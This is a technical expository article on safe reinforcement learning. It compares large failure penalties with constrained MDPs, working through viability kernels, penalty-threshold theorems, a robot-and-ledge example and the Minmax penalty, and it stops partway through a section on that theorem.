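# Large penalties, constraints and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

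## Two ways to ask for safety, and three meanings of "the same"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward or penalty after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring better results. The method has produced superhuman players of Go and StarCraft, and controllers for complicated robots. In most of these cases, the agent made its mistakes in a simulator. Safety becomes a concern when the agent might cause an unacceptable outcome, such as a robot falling off a ledge, a car hitting a pedestrian, or a controller damaging a power grid.

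A designer who wants to keep an agent away from such outcomes has two broad options. One is to assign them a large cost and let the agent minimise its expected total cost as usual. The other is to leave the costs alone, require that the agent fail no more often than some limit, and use an algorithm built to respect that limit. Much research has gone into the second option. It is fair to ask whether that research was needed, since a big enough cost seems as though it should have the same effect.

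### The model underneath both

Both options start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The standard definition, given in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. A task cost $c$, such as time or energy, can replace the reward, since a cost is a reward with the sign flipped.

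A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks the action in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over actions given the state, so a policy may be a firm instruction ("at the fork, go left") or a weighted coin toss. Because the environment is partly random, a policy does not settle what will happen, only how likely each course of events is. The expected cost averages over them:

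$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of a cost once for each step it lies in the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 1,000 incurred fifty steps from now has a weight of only about 5 today, which matters a good deal if the cost stands for a catastrophe. For short tasks that are sure to end, one can set $\gamma = 1$, so that costs are not discounted.

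Some states are unsafe; call the set of them $F$. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, treat failure as final: once the system enters $F$, the run is over. They also point out that steering clear of $F$ one step at a time is not enough. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but no action open to it will prevent the crash. The states from which the system can still avoid failure for ever make up what they call the viability kernel. How much failure a policy brings with it is then

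$$J_F(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the agent enters } F \text{ at step } t\}\Big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. Since a run contains at most one failure, without discounting $J_F$ is simply the probability of ever failing. With discounting, a late failure counts for less than an early one.

### A price or a limit

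In the penalised problem the designer chooses a penalty $C$ and the agent minimises everything together:

$$\min_\pi\; J(\pi)+C\,J_F(\pi)$$

Penalising failure became ordinary engineering practice without much theory behind it. Massiani and colleagues report that engineers commonly penalise failure in reinforcement learning, treat the size of the penalty as a heuristic, and frequently run the resulting controllers on real systems.

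The constrained problem keeps the two quantities apart:

$$\min_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_F(\pi)\le d$$

An MDP with a limit of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and $d$ is the risk budget, for example a 0.5% chance of failure. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which papers such as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cite for the definition. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and one chapter covers flow control in a single-server queue. The book is not mainly about safety in the present sense, but a network operator who wants to maximize traffic under a limit on delay has the same mathematical problem as a designer who wants a robot to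 arrive quickly under a limit on falls.

"Safe" has a fairly weak meaning in this framework. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) counts a policy as unsafe when its expected cost exceeds the bound, so a policy that drops the robot once in 200 runs is safe under a budget of 0.005. A designer who will accept no falls sets $d = 0$. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) also mentions limits on the chance that total cost passes a threshold, on the average of the worst outcomes, and on the expected cost in each state separately.

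Price and limit are close relatives algebraically. The usual way to attack a CMDP moves the limit into the objective with the help of a price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\min_\pi\; J(\pi)+\lambda\big(J_F(\pi)-d\big)$$

If $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant that no policy can change, which leaves the penalised problem with $C=\lambda$. The constrained and penalised problems differ in how the size of the penalty is set. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), an announcement of a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In normal reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be profitable. In the constrained version, the designer fixes an acceptable collision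 rate, and the fine rises until the car meets it.

### The robot and the ledge

A small example makes the comparison concrete. A robot has to get to the far side of a gap. It can cross a ledge, which takes 5 steps and carries a 0.01 probability of a fall over the whole crossing, or take a detour, which takes 10 steps and never ends in a fall. Each step costs 1, there is no discounting, and a fall costs $C$ on top of the five steps. The expected costs are

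$$\text{ledge: } 5+0.01\,C \qquad\qquad \text{detour: } 10$$

and they are equal at $C = 500$. With a penalty of 100 the ledge costs 6 on average and is the better route. With a penalty of 1,000 it costs 15, and the robot should walk round. Raising the penalty further, to a million say, changes the numbers and leaves the choice of route as it was.

Put as a constraint, a risk budget of zero forces the detour and a budget of 0.01 or more permits the ledge, which the robot then takes because it is shorter. A fixed penalty can reproduce either result, by sitting above or below 500. (A budget in between, such as 0.005, allows the robot to use the ledge on some runs and not on others, and there the match with a fixed penalty breaks down, for reasons that belong with the treatment of risk budgets.)

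### Three questions in one

The ledge example makes it attractive to think that safe reinforcement learning is just expected-cost minimisation, provided unsafe states cost enough. This claim draws on the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, which holds that a single reward signal can express whatever we mean by goals and purposes. In a 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the reinforcement learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári notes that every MDP is trivially a CMDP with no constraints, and asks whether CMDPs add much to MDPs. Ray and colleagues had already taken the opposing view in 2019, when they proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration because they thought the task and safety should be specified separately.

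"The same" can mean at least three things here, and a person may well accept the claim in one sense and reject it in another.

**Is the best policy the same?** This question concerns the optimal policies themselves, not how an agent learns them. Massiani and colleagues ask under what conditions on the penalty solutions of the penalised problem also solve the constrained one. For the ledge with a zero budget, any $C$ above 500 is enough. Their theorem shows that a large enough penalty also works for a wide class of systems in which failure is avoidable.

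**Is that policy as easy to find?** Two problems can share a solution and still differ in how hard it is to reach. The designer of a real robot does not know the 0.01 and so cannot work out the 500. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can check, before running the algorithm, which penalty corresponds to the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, describes a similar problem with a related kind of penalty, which applies when the agent exceeds its budget. Large coefficients can amplify the noise in the gradient estimates that drive learning, and can make the agent too cautious. When the penalty for a fall is a million, one unlucky run shifts the robot's average by far more than any saving in steps, and the robot may take a very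 long time to learn which of two equally risky routes is shorter.

**Is the agent as safe while it is still learning?** Suppose $C$ is 1,000, which is more than enough to make the detour the better choice, and the robot at first knows only that the ledge is shorter. The penalty doesn't affect the robot's behaviour until it first falls, which takes a hundred crossings on average. After enough falls, it settles on the detour, which is the right final policy. Ray and colleagues' second objection to a fixed penalty is that even if it makes the optimal policy safe, it doesn't account for a requirement to be safe throughout training.

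That objection also applies to constraints. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework characterises which policies are acceptable but does not by itself describe how to stay within the limits during exploration. An agent that raises its penalty for falling only after it has fallen too often has already broken the limit. Simão and colleagues observe that most agents designed for CMDPs guarantee safety only after the learning phase. Obeying a constraint from the start of training therefore requires additional methods. A sufficient penalty does not settle the matter either. Massiani and colleagues state explicitly that their subject is the optimal controller, not learning safely.

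### Where the failures happen

How much safety during learning matters depends on where the agent learns. Simão and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the common one, the agent trains in a simulator assumed to be perfect, and constraint violations count only once it is deployed in the real environment. A thousand simulated falls just take some computing time. In what they call the true setting, the agent learns by acting directly in the world and must not violate the constraints even on its first attempt.

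*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, draws much the same contrast in discussing "safe exploration", one of the problems it names. An agent exploring an Atari game can lose some score or run into an enemy, whereas a robot helicopter can hit the ground, and a badly chosen action elsewhere may trap the agent in a state it cannot get out of. The paper calls this arguably the most studied of the problems it discusses, and Ray and colleagues trace work on it back to 2008. The problem arises partly because standard exploration rules do not account for danger. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action a fixed fraction of the time, so a robot that already knows the detour is better will still step on to the ledge whenever the random draw selects that action.

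A competent agent will not necessarily be careful without special encouragement, as Evan Hubinger explains in *Exploring safe exploration*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Training usually proceeds in episodes, and the agent's reward depends on what happens within the current one. The agent therefore has a reason to explore when the benefit comes within the episode, but not when it comes only in later ones. Designers have to add an incentive for the second kind of exploration, and that incentive can conflict with doing well in the current episode. In the comments, Aray, who worked on Safety Gym, repeats a joke that with current methods an agent learns not to run into a wall by running into a wall millions of times.

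The obvious way to avoid dangerous exploration is to stay in a simulator, and this is often a good option. Ray and colleagues doubted that it would always be available, because human behaviour and very complex systems are hard to simulate accurately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* likewise says that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, though an agent might learn about the dangers in simulation and then explore more cautiously outside it. Designers of simple machines can also hard-code an override, such as one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works as long as they can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

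Research on safe reinforcement learning does not always cover everything in the definition it cites. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, another set of test environments, cites a definition that includes both learning and deployment, but places safe exploration during training outside its scope. Limiting the scope this way is reasonable, but a good result on a benchmark may therefore concern only the finished policy.

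The ledge as described so far cannot show what is at stake in learning, because the fall probability is a known number and there is nothing to discover. A second version repairs this. With probability 0.9 the ledge is sound and never gives way. With probability 0.1 it is cracked, and then each crossing carries a 0.1 probability of a fall. The average is

$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times 0.1=0.01$$

as before. For a robot that makes the trip once and has no means of inspecting the ledge, nothing has changed, and the choice still switches at $C = 500$. But the crack, if there is one, will be there tomorrow as well, and a robot that makes the trip every day has something to find out. On a sound ledge it should cross whatever a fall costs. On a cracked one the expected cost is $5+0.1\,C$, and it should stay off as soon as $C$ exceeds 50. With a penalty of 1,000, then, a robot that consults only the average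 takes the detour for ever, although nine times in ten the ledge would have held. With a penalty of 300 it takes the ledge, and if the ledge is cracked it learns this by falling.

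## When failure can be avoided entirely, a finite penalty is enough

Suppose that an agent already knows its environment perfectly and can compute the best policy. If the system has no randomness, a large enough penalty then produces the same behaviour as a ban on failure, under fairly mild conditions. Massiani and colleagues proved this in *Safe Value Functions*, and their theorem is the strongest support for the view that safety is only a matter of setting penalties high enough.

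Their paper maximises rewards instead of minimising costs, and it is easier to do the same here. So $r$ is the reward for a step, $p$ is the penalty for failure (the $C$ of the ledge example), and the value of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects starting from that state.

### States that are already lost

A ban on only the actions that lead directly to a failed state would not have saved the car ten metres from the wall. The car could still accelerate while the next metre of road was clear, and would then have no permitted action left.

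The viability kernel deals with this by looking at the whole future:

$$\mathcal{X}_V=\{x:\ \text{some policy starting from } x \text{ never enters } F\}$$

A state is doomed if it is not yet a failure but lies outside the kernel. An agent in the kernel always has at least one action that keeps it there, because otherwise its current state would be outside the kernel. An agent that leaves the kernel cannot return before it fails, because any state from which it could return safely would itself be in the kernel. To avoid failure forever, an agent in the kernel therefore only has to choose an action at each step that keeps it there.

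It also simplifies the problem with a risk budget of zero. Keeping only the states in the kernel, and removing every action that leads out of it, turns the original MDP into an ordinary MDP with no constraint. As Massiani and colleagues point out, the zero-risk problem therefore has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state. CMDPs in general have neither property, which is one reason the theorem covers only a budget of zero.

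In a small deterministic problem, the designer can find the kernel by working backwards from the failed states. Safety is then essentially trivial, as Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) remark in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, the calculation is usually infeasible. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a version of the kernel that looks only a limited number of steps ahead. A penalty is attractive because the designer has to mark only the failed states, and the optimisation then finds the states from which failure is unavoidable.

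### Why some finite penalty suffices

The proof assumes that every doomed state leads to failure within a fixed number of steps $T_f$, whatever the agent does. For a car, $T_f$ is roughly the time it takes to brake to a standstill, because the driver can still prevent any collision further off than that.

Consider an agent in a doomed state. It will pay the penalty within $T_f$ steps, and by then discounting has shrunk the penalty to no less than $\gamma^{T_f}p$. Until then it can collect some reward, but only so much. If $R_U$ is the highest reward for a single step anywhere outside the kernel, the value of the state with penalty $p$ is at most

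$$V_p(x)\ \le\ R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}\;-\;\gamma^{T_f}\,p$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second drags the value down without limit as $p$ grows.

Inside the kernel the penalty has no such power. The agent always has some policy that never fails and so never pays, and the value of a viable state cannot drop below what the best such policy earns. Write $V(x)$ for that amount. As $p$ rises, the doomed states sink and the viable ones stay at or above $V$, until the best doomed state is worse than the worst viable one by enough to outweigh any reward for the step across. In symbols,

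$$R_{\text{out}}+\gamma\,\sup_{\text{outside}}V_p\;<\;R_{\text{in}}+\gamma\,\inf_{\text{inside}}V$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any step that does not end in the kernel and $R_{\text{in}}$ the lowest reward for a step that does. Massiani and colleagues call this the zeroth-order condition, since it compares the values themselves and not how fast they change.

This condition rules out every policy that starts inside the kernel and eventually enters $F$. Such a policy has a last step inside the kernel. A second policy can copy it up to that step and then, instead of leaving, do as well as possible without ever failing. Both collect the same rewards up to the switch, and the condition makes the second strictly better from there on, so a policy that fails cannot be optimal. Among policies that never fail, the penalty is never applied, so the penalised and constrained problems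 rank them in the same order and have the same optimal policies.

Nothing in the argument breaks if $p$ is larger still. A designer who overshoots the threshold by a factor of a thousand gets the same optimal policies, and the values inside the kernel do not move. (Numerical trouble with very large penalties is another matter, and it concerns finding the policy, not which policy is best.)

Many penalties are not exact at any finite size. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the constraint violation, typically match the constrained problem only as their coefficient goes to infinity. For example, suppose an agent can gain $g$ by failing and does so with probability $\theta$. If the penalty is $p\,\theta^2$, the agent's net gain is $g\theta-p\theta^2$, which is largest at $\theta=g/2p$. That is above zero for every finite $p$, because the penalty for a very small violation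 is almost zero. If the penalty is instead proportional to the risk, $p\,\theta$, the net gain is $(g-p)\theta$, and once $p$ exceeds $g$ the best choice is exactly $\theta=0$. A fixed penalty $p$ for each failure has this form in expectation.

### What sets the size of the threshold

Putting the bound on doomed states into the zeroth-order condition and solving for $p$ gives the threshold in discrete time:

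$$p^\star=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\,R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}\;-\;\inf_{\text{inside}}V\right]$$

Every penalty above $p^\star$ works. The bracket measures the agent's incentive to fail. Its first term is the most the agent could collect on the way to failure, and the second is the extra reward for the step that takes it out of the kernel. The third, which is subtracted, is what the agent would earn by staying safe from the viable state where doing so earns the least. If that return is low, for example because the agent would get a negative reward at each step of a long path, the threshold is higher. The factor in front corrects for delay, since a penalty that arrives $T_f$ steps late is discounted by $\gamma^{T_f}$ and has to be scaled up to compensate.

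In general $p^\star$ is on the safe side. A smaller penalty may do, and computing the smallest one usually requires knowledge of the system that nobody has. Thomas and colleagues give a cruder formula that asks for less. In their version an agent that fails stays failed and pays $C$ on every step from then on. A doomed action earns at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for ever, while a safe action earns at least $r_{\min}$ for ever. Comparing the two sums gives

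$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, failure at most ten steps away and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of only 0.11 per step is enough, equivalent to a single penalty of about 11. With a discount factor of 0.6, the required penalty rises to 164 per step.

### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues fully work out one case in continuous time. A robot drives along a shelf of length $L$ at speed $v$, and its task is to reach the far end. Its reward is $-1$ per unit of time while it is on the shelf short of the far end, and 0 once it is there. If it drives off the near edge, it falls for a time $T_f$ and then breaks on the floor. The reward function mistakenly gives the robot $+1$ per unit of time during the fall, which is the kind of mistake designers do make. The doomed states are the positions in mid-air.

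A discount time $\tau$ plays the part of the discount factor, with $\gamma=e^{-1/\tau}$, so a small $\tau$ means a short-sighted robot. At the near edge, where falling is most tempting, the robot compares the long drive with the drop, and the drive wins if

$$p\;>\;p^\star=\tau\left(2-e^{-L/(v\tau)}\right)e^{T_f/\tau}-\tau$$

With $L=1$, $v=0.2$ and $\tau=1$, the drive lasts 5 units of time, and $p^\star$ is about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit and about 295 if it lasts 5. Nearly all of this increase compensates for the longer delay before the penalty. Discounted back to the moment the robot drives off the edge, the two penalties are worth 1.6 and 2.0. The rest of the increase offsets the slightly greater reward that the robot collects during the longer fall.

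The formula gives the following thresholds for a short-sighted robot and for one whose discount time is ten times as long.

| Duration of the fall, $T_f$ | Threshold with $\tau=1$ | Threshold with $\tau=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 295 | 13 |
| 10 | about 44,000 | 28 |

A short-sighted agent thus needs an enormous penalty when failure is slow, since the threshold grows exponentially in $T_f/\tau$. Making the agent more patient is an easy remedy, but it has drawbacks. In the first row, the patient robot needs a slightly larger penalty because it discounts the five units of tedious driving required for safety less heavily. The discount time also affects the task, and a designer may have good reasons not to change it.

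Another remedy, which Massiani and colleagues connect to the engineers' motto "fail fast", is to penalise an earlier doomed state rather than a later one it leads to. In the shelf example, the designer could penalise the robot for crossing the edge instead of for hitting the floor. This removes the delay, so for the robot with $\tau=1$ a penalty of 2 is enough, however long the fall. The designer must know at least some of the doomed states in advance, which is easy for a shelf but may not be for a walking robot.

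### How ordinary reward design raises the threshold

Rewarding a robot for falling is an extreme form of a common mistake. The same paper illustrates a milder form with a simplified satellite that has a height, a vertical speed and a small thruster. The satellite fails if it sinks to height 1, where it crashes, or rises to height 15, where it loses radio contact. Its task is to settle at height 10. The values were computed by brute force on a grid of 401 by 301 states, with one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.6.

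If the reward is 1 for resting at height 10 and 0 for everything else, any penalty above zero is enough. The satellite can reach its target from every viable state and from no doomed one, so completing the task already requires staying safe. But designers seldom use rewards this sparse, because the agent has very little to learn from until it reaches the target by chance. They add rewards that guide the agent toward the target, which is called reward shaping.

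One such hint gives the satellite a reward of 1 for every second it spends within a distance of 1 from the target height, regardless of speed. Even a satellite moving too fast to stop before it is lost collects this reward as it passes through, and the required penalty rises to 111. Another hint subtracts 1 for every second at high speed, plus a small amount for using the thruster. Surviving from some viable states requires moving fast and thrusting hard, so under this hint a quick failure can look better than survival, and the penalty has to be at least 136. In both cases the penalty is about a hundred times the size of the individual rewards. Much of the reason is the low discount factor, which reduces a penalty of 111 to only 1.1 when it arrives nine seconds later.

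Massiani and colleagues draw from this the rule of thumb that extra rewards inside the kernel and extra costs outside it never raise the threshold and may lower it. Extra rewards outside the kernel and extra costs inside it can raise the threshold. A designer who doesn't know the kernel can't apply the rule exactly, but may well know of some states that are certainly viable or certain to lead to failure.

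### What the theorem leaves out

The first assumption is that the dynamics are deterministic, so that an action in a state always has the same result. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to hold under disturbances if the viability kernel is replaced with a stricter set, the states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbances are. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* defines its kernel this way, against an adversary who sees the agent's action before choosing the disturbance, though its method caps the value of the task at a separately learned measure of safety instead of using a penalty. In some environments the stricter set is empty, because no policy is certain to avoid failure. The theorem then guarantees nothing, and how large a penalty must be depends on how much the agent's actions influence the outcome, as Nangue Tasse,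 Love and colleagues (2023) show in *ROSARL*.

The bound on the time to failure conflicts with the smooth equations that engineers normally use. A pencil balanced on its tip, slightly off centre, takes longer to fall the nearer it starts to perfect balance, and in the equations that time has no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues accept the conflict and argue that the error lies in the equations. A standard model of walking implies that a robot could be unable to avoid falling and yet take infinitely many steps before it falls, whereas numerical studies of similar models find that if a walker can avoid falling, it can stop within two steps. They also cite a study of honeybees, which land by extending their legs even though their approach follows a curve that in theory never reaches the ground.

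This reply is fair for legged robots and bees but less reassuring for computation. Any simulator with finitely many states satisfies the assumption, as the satellite's grid did even though its underlying equations do not. But $T_f$ may then be finite but very long, and the threshold grows exponentially with $T_f$.

The last assumption, that the value of each state is an exact and separate number, matters most for current practice. A neural network stores all its values in shared weights, so pushing down the values of doomed states can also shift those of the viable states next to them. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold in this case, and leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees a safe and optimal policy. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) also warns that a learned approximate policy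 may violate the constraints, especially in situations unlike its training. Its analysis does show something weaker, that if the penalty is large enough and a safe policy exists, then close to each action of the optimal policy there is an action that satisfies the constraints and still makes progress on the task. This is a reason to let a planner with explicit constraints adjust the actions the learned policy proposes.

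*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) shows how accurate a network must be when an agent's only task is to survive. The agent earns 1 for each safe step, and the episode ends when it fails. With a discount factor of 0.99, a viable state is worth 100. If a doomed state always leads to failure within ten steps, it is worth at most 9.6. The gap is wide enough that, by the paper's theorem, a network's value estimates could be wrong by up to about 45 at every state and a suitable cut-off would still mark out a region in which the agent can stay safe for ever.

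In practice, a standard network that Tan and colleagues trained to balance a pole on a cart survived for an average of 493 out of a possible 500 steps. But when they sampled states from across the whole state space, the learned values met the conditions for marking out such a region at only 48% of them. Limiting the network's output to the possible range of values raised this to 75%, with a perfect score of 500. A high score is poor evidence that a network has learned where the edge of the kernel is, because training corrects the values of the states that an agent visits, and a good agent spends little time near the edge.

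### Agents that keep some randomness

Even with exact values, the theorem doesn't cover entropy-regularised methods, a popular family of algorithms of which soft actor-critic is the best known. These methods give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, which helps it explore. A parameter $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy then takes action $a$ in state $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{q(x,a)/\alpha}$, where $q(x,a)$ is the value of taking that action. Since an exponential is never zero, any finite penalty leaves some chance that the agent steps off the cliff, so it can't reproduce the constrained policy exactly.

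In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved that, for any small probability $\delta$, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy gives each action that leaves the kernel a probability of at most $\delta$. On all other actions, the policy comes as close as one likes to that of the constrained problem. Their proof implies that the penalty sufficient for the first part grows in proportion to the temperature and only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so each tenfold reduction in $\delta$ adds the same amount to the penalty. The sufficient penalty still grows exponentially with the delay before failure, unless the designer penalizes doomed states early.

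Even a small $\delta$ can add up to a large risk, because it applies at every step. An agent that spends 1,000 steps beside a cliff, with a probability of 0.001 of stepping off each time, has a 63% probability of falling. A simple remedy, which engineers often use, is to switch off the randomness after training and let the agent take its most probable action in each state. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues show that this policy never leaves the kernel if the penalty is above some finite threshold.

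The randomness during training also has a benefit. Fewer actions are safe close to the edge of the kernel, so an agent rewarded for varying its actions stays further away. In an experiment from the same paper, agents were trained to lean a pendulum towards an angle of 40°, from which their motor was too weak to recover, with a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90°. Under moderate random disturbances to the motor after training, agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, while those trained at 0.5 avoided it in every episode. The agents trained at 0.5 leaned less far towards the target, however. In a second experiment, with a one-legged hopping robot, some of the agents trained at high temperatures stopped hopping and stood still.

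## When some risk is unavoidable, the penalty sets a price

Massiani and colleagues could show that a finite penalty is enough because, in their deterministic systems, a safe policy never pays it. In many environments no such policy exists. Suppose that loose rock hangs over the detour, and that a robot walking under it has a 0.001 probability of ending up at the bottom of the gap. The expected costs of the two routes are then

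$$\text{ledge: } 5+0.01\,C \qquad\qquad \text{detour: } 10+0.001\,C$$

and the penalty appears in both. The costs are equal when $C$ is $5/0.009$, or about 556. Above that figure the robot spends five extra steps to cut its probability of falling by 0.009. Below it, the robot saves the steps and accepts the risk.

The penalty now determines how many extra steps the robot will take to make a fall less likely. With $C=1{,}000$, it will take up to one extra step for each 0.001 reduction in the probability of a fall, and with $C=10{,}000$ it will take up to ten. No penalty can make falls impossible. At most, a penalty makes the agent choose the policy that fails least often. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe policy this way, as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting point. By their definition, a policy that fails half the time is safe if no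 other policy fails less often.

### How large the penalty must be

Write $q(\pi)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ ever fails, and leave out discounting for now. Let $\pi^\star$ be a policy with the lowest failure probability and $\pi$ any riskier one. The agent prefers $\pi^\star$ when $J(\pi^\star)+C\,q(\pi^\star)<J(\pi)+C\,q(\pi)$, which rearranges to

$$C>\frac{J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi)}{q(\pi)-q(\pi^\star)}$$

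The top of the fraction is what the agent saves on the task by taking the extra risk, and the bottom is the extra risk. If there are finitely many policies, the saving can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest task cost, and the extra risk can't be less than $\delta$, the smallest non-zero gap between two failure probabilities. So it is enough that

$$C>\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\delta}$$

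For the original ledge, without the loose rock, this gives $5/0.01=500$, which is exactly the threshold. Usually the condition gives a larger penalty than necessary. For example, suppose the loose rock is there and the robot can also crawl along the ledge, which takes 7 steps and has a 0.002 probability of a fall. The smallest gap in fall probability is now the 0.001 between crawling and the detour, so the condition gives $5/0.001=5{,}000$. The actual threshold is 3,000, because the detour takes only three more steps than crawling.

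An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and without a separate constraint, one of them is always optimal. So some finite penalty is always enough in such an MDP, though it may have to be enormous if two policies differ only slightly in risk.

With continuous choices even this can fail. Suppose the robot can pick any path between the edge and a safer line further in. A number $w$ from 0 to 1 describes how far in it walks, the task cost is $5+5w$, and the probability of a fall is $0.001+0.01(1-w)^2$. The safest path is $w=1$. But for any penalty above 250, the expected total cost is lowest at

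$$1-w=\frac{250}{C}$$

so the robot always stops a little short of the safest path, because the last bit of distance costs as much as any other and removes almost no risk. The excess risk is $625/C^2$. It falls from 0.000625 at a penalty of 1,000 to about 0.000006 at 10,000, and never reaches zero.

A finite penalty can remove the excess risk only if the saving per unit of extra risk has an upper limit, however small the gaps between paths. If the avoidable part of the risk were $0.01(1-w)$ instead, paths could still differ by arbitrarily small amounts, yet any penalty above 500 would send the robot to $w=1$. In the original example, no finite penalty removes the excess risk altogether, but a designer who can tolerate an excess risk of one in a million may not care much.

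### Late failures and excessive caution

Discounting causes a worse problem here than in the deterministic case. There, a designer could make up for a long delay before failure by scaling up the penalty, since the safe policy never incurred it. When every policy sometimes fails, scaling up the penalty lowers the expected return of all of them.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. One policy fails immediately with probability 0.05, and another fails with probability 0.20, but only after 200 steps, when discounting has reduced the penalty to 13% of its original size. Their expected penalties are $0.05\,C$ and about $0.027\,C$. The second policy fails four times as often but has the lower expected penalty at every value of $C$, and increasing $C$ only strengthens the agent's preference for it. The second policy would have the higher expected penalty with a discount factor of 0.999, or with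 no discounting, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume in their theory.

The other distortion comes from setting the penalty too high. Suppose the robot can also stay where it is, and an episode ends after 100 steps even if it has not arrived. Standing still then gives a total reward of −100 and never leads to a fall. The best choice depends on the penalty as follows.

| Penalty for a fall | Best choice | Task cost | Probability of a fall |
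|---|---|---|---|
| Below 250 | Walk along the ledge | 5 | 0.01 |
| 250 to 3,000 | Crawl along the ledge | 7 | 0.002 |
| 3,000 to 90,000 | Take the detour | 10 | 0.001 |
| Above 90,000 | Stand still | 100 | 0 |

If a designer sets the penalty at a million as a precaution, the robot never sets off. The large penalty changes the best policy and doesn't just slow learning, whereas in a deterministic system, raising the penalty past the threshold left the best policy unchanged.

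Minimising risk is not always worthwhile either. If a fall does damage equivalent to 1,000 steps, the robot should crawl, because the detour adds three steps to every trip and prevents an average of only one step's worth of damage. A designer who raises the penalty until the agent minimises failures is ignoring how much damage a failure does.

### The Minmax penalty

Applying the gap condition requires knowing the range of task costs and the smallest difference in risk, and a designer rarely knows either. In 2023, Nangue Tasse and colleagues proposed deriving a sufficient penalty from two properties of the environment. They consider tasks that end in either a safe goal or an unsafe state, and only policies that are certain to reach one of these. This excludes standing still forever, so it can't count as a safe policy.

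The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all these policies. Controllability, written $\kappa$ here, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of different policies, one finds the starting state from which their probabilities of finishing safely differ most. The smallest such difference over all pairs is $\kappa$. If each ordinary reward lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the Minmax penalty is

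$$\bar R=\min\Big\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\}$$

The agent receives this negative number in place of its usual reward whenever it enters an unsafe state. The formula resembles the gap condition, with the diameter times the spread of rewards as an upper limit on the task reward at stake, and $\kappa$ in place of $\delta$. On the original ledge, with rewards between $-1$ and 0, a diameter of 10 and a controllability of 0.01, the formula gives a penalty of 1,000, twice what is needed.

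Their main example is a "chain-walk" with four states: a start, a middle state, a safe goal beyond it, and an unsafe state next to the start. From the start, one action leads to the middle state with probability $1-p$ and to the unsafe state with probability $p$. The other action swaps these probabilities. From the middle state, the agent reaches the goal with probability $1-p$ on each attempt and otherwise stays put. Every step gives a reward of $-1$.

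With $p=0$ there is no randomness. The agent can reach the goal in two steps or the unsafe state in one, so if entering the unsafe state is penalised no more than an ordinary step, it goes there to end the episode sooner. The penalty has to exceed 2 to prevent this. The formula also gives 2, since $D=2$ and $\kappa=1$. As $p$ rises towards 0.5, the two actions become more alike and $\kappa=1-2p$ shrinks, so the formula gives 4 at $p=0.25$ and 10 at $p=0.4$.

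### Problems with the theorem

According to the 2023 theorem, any penalty harsher than the Minmax penalty leads to a safe optimal policy and any milder penalty leads to an unsafe one, in both cases whatever the task rewards are.

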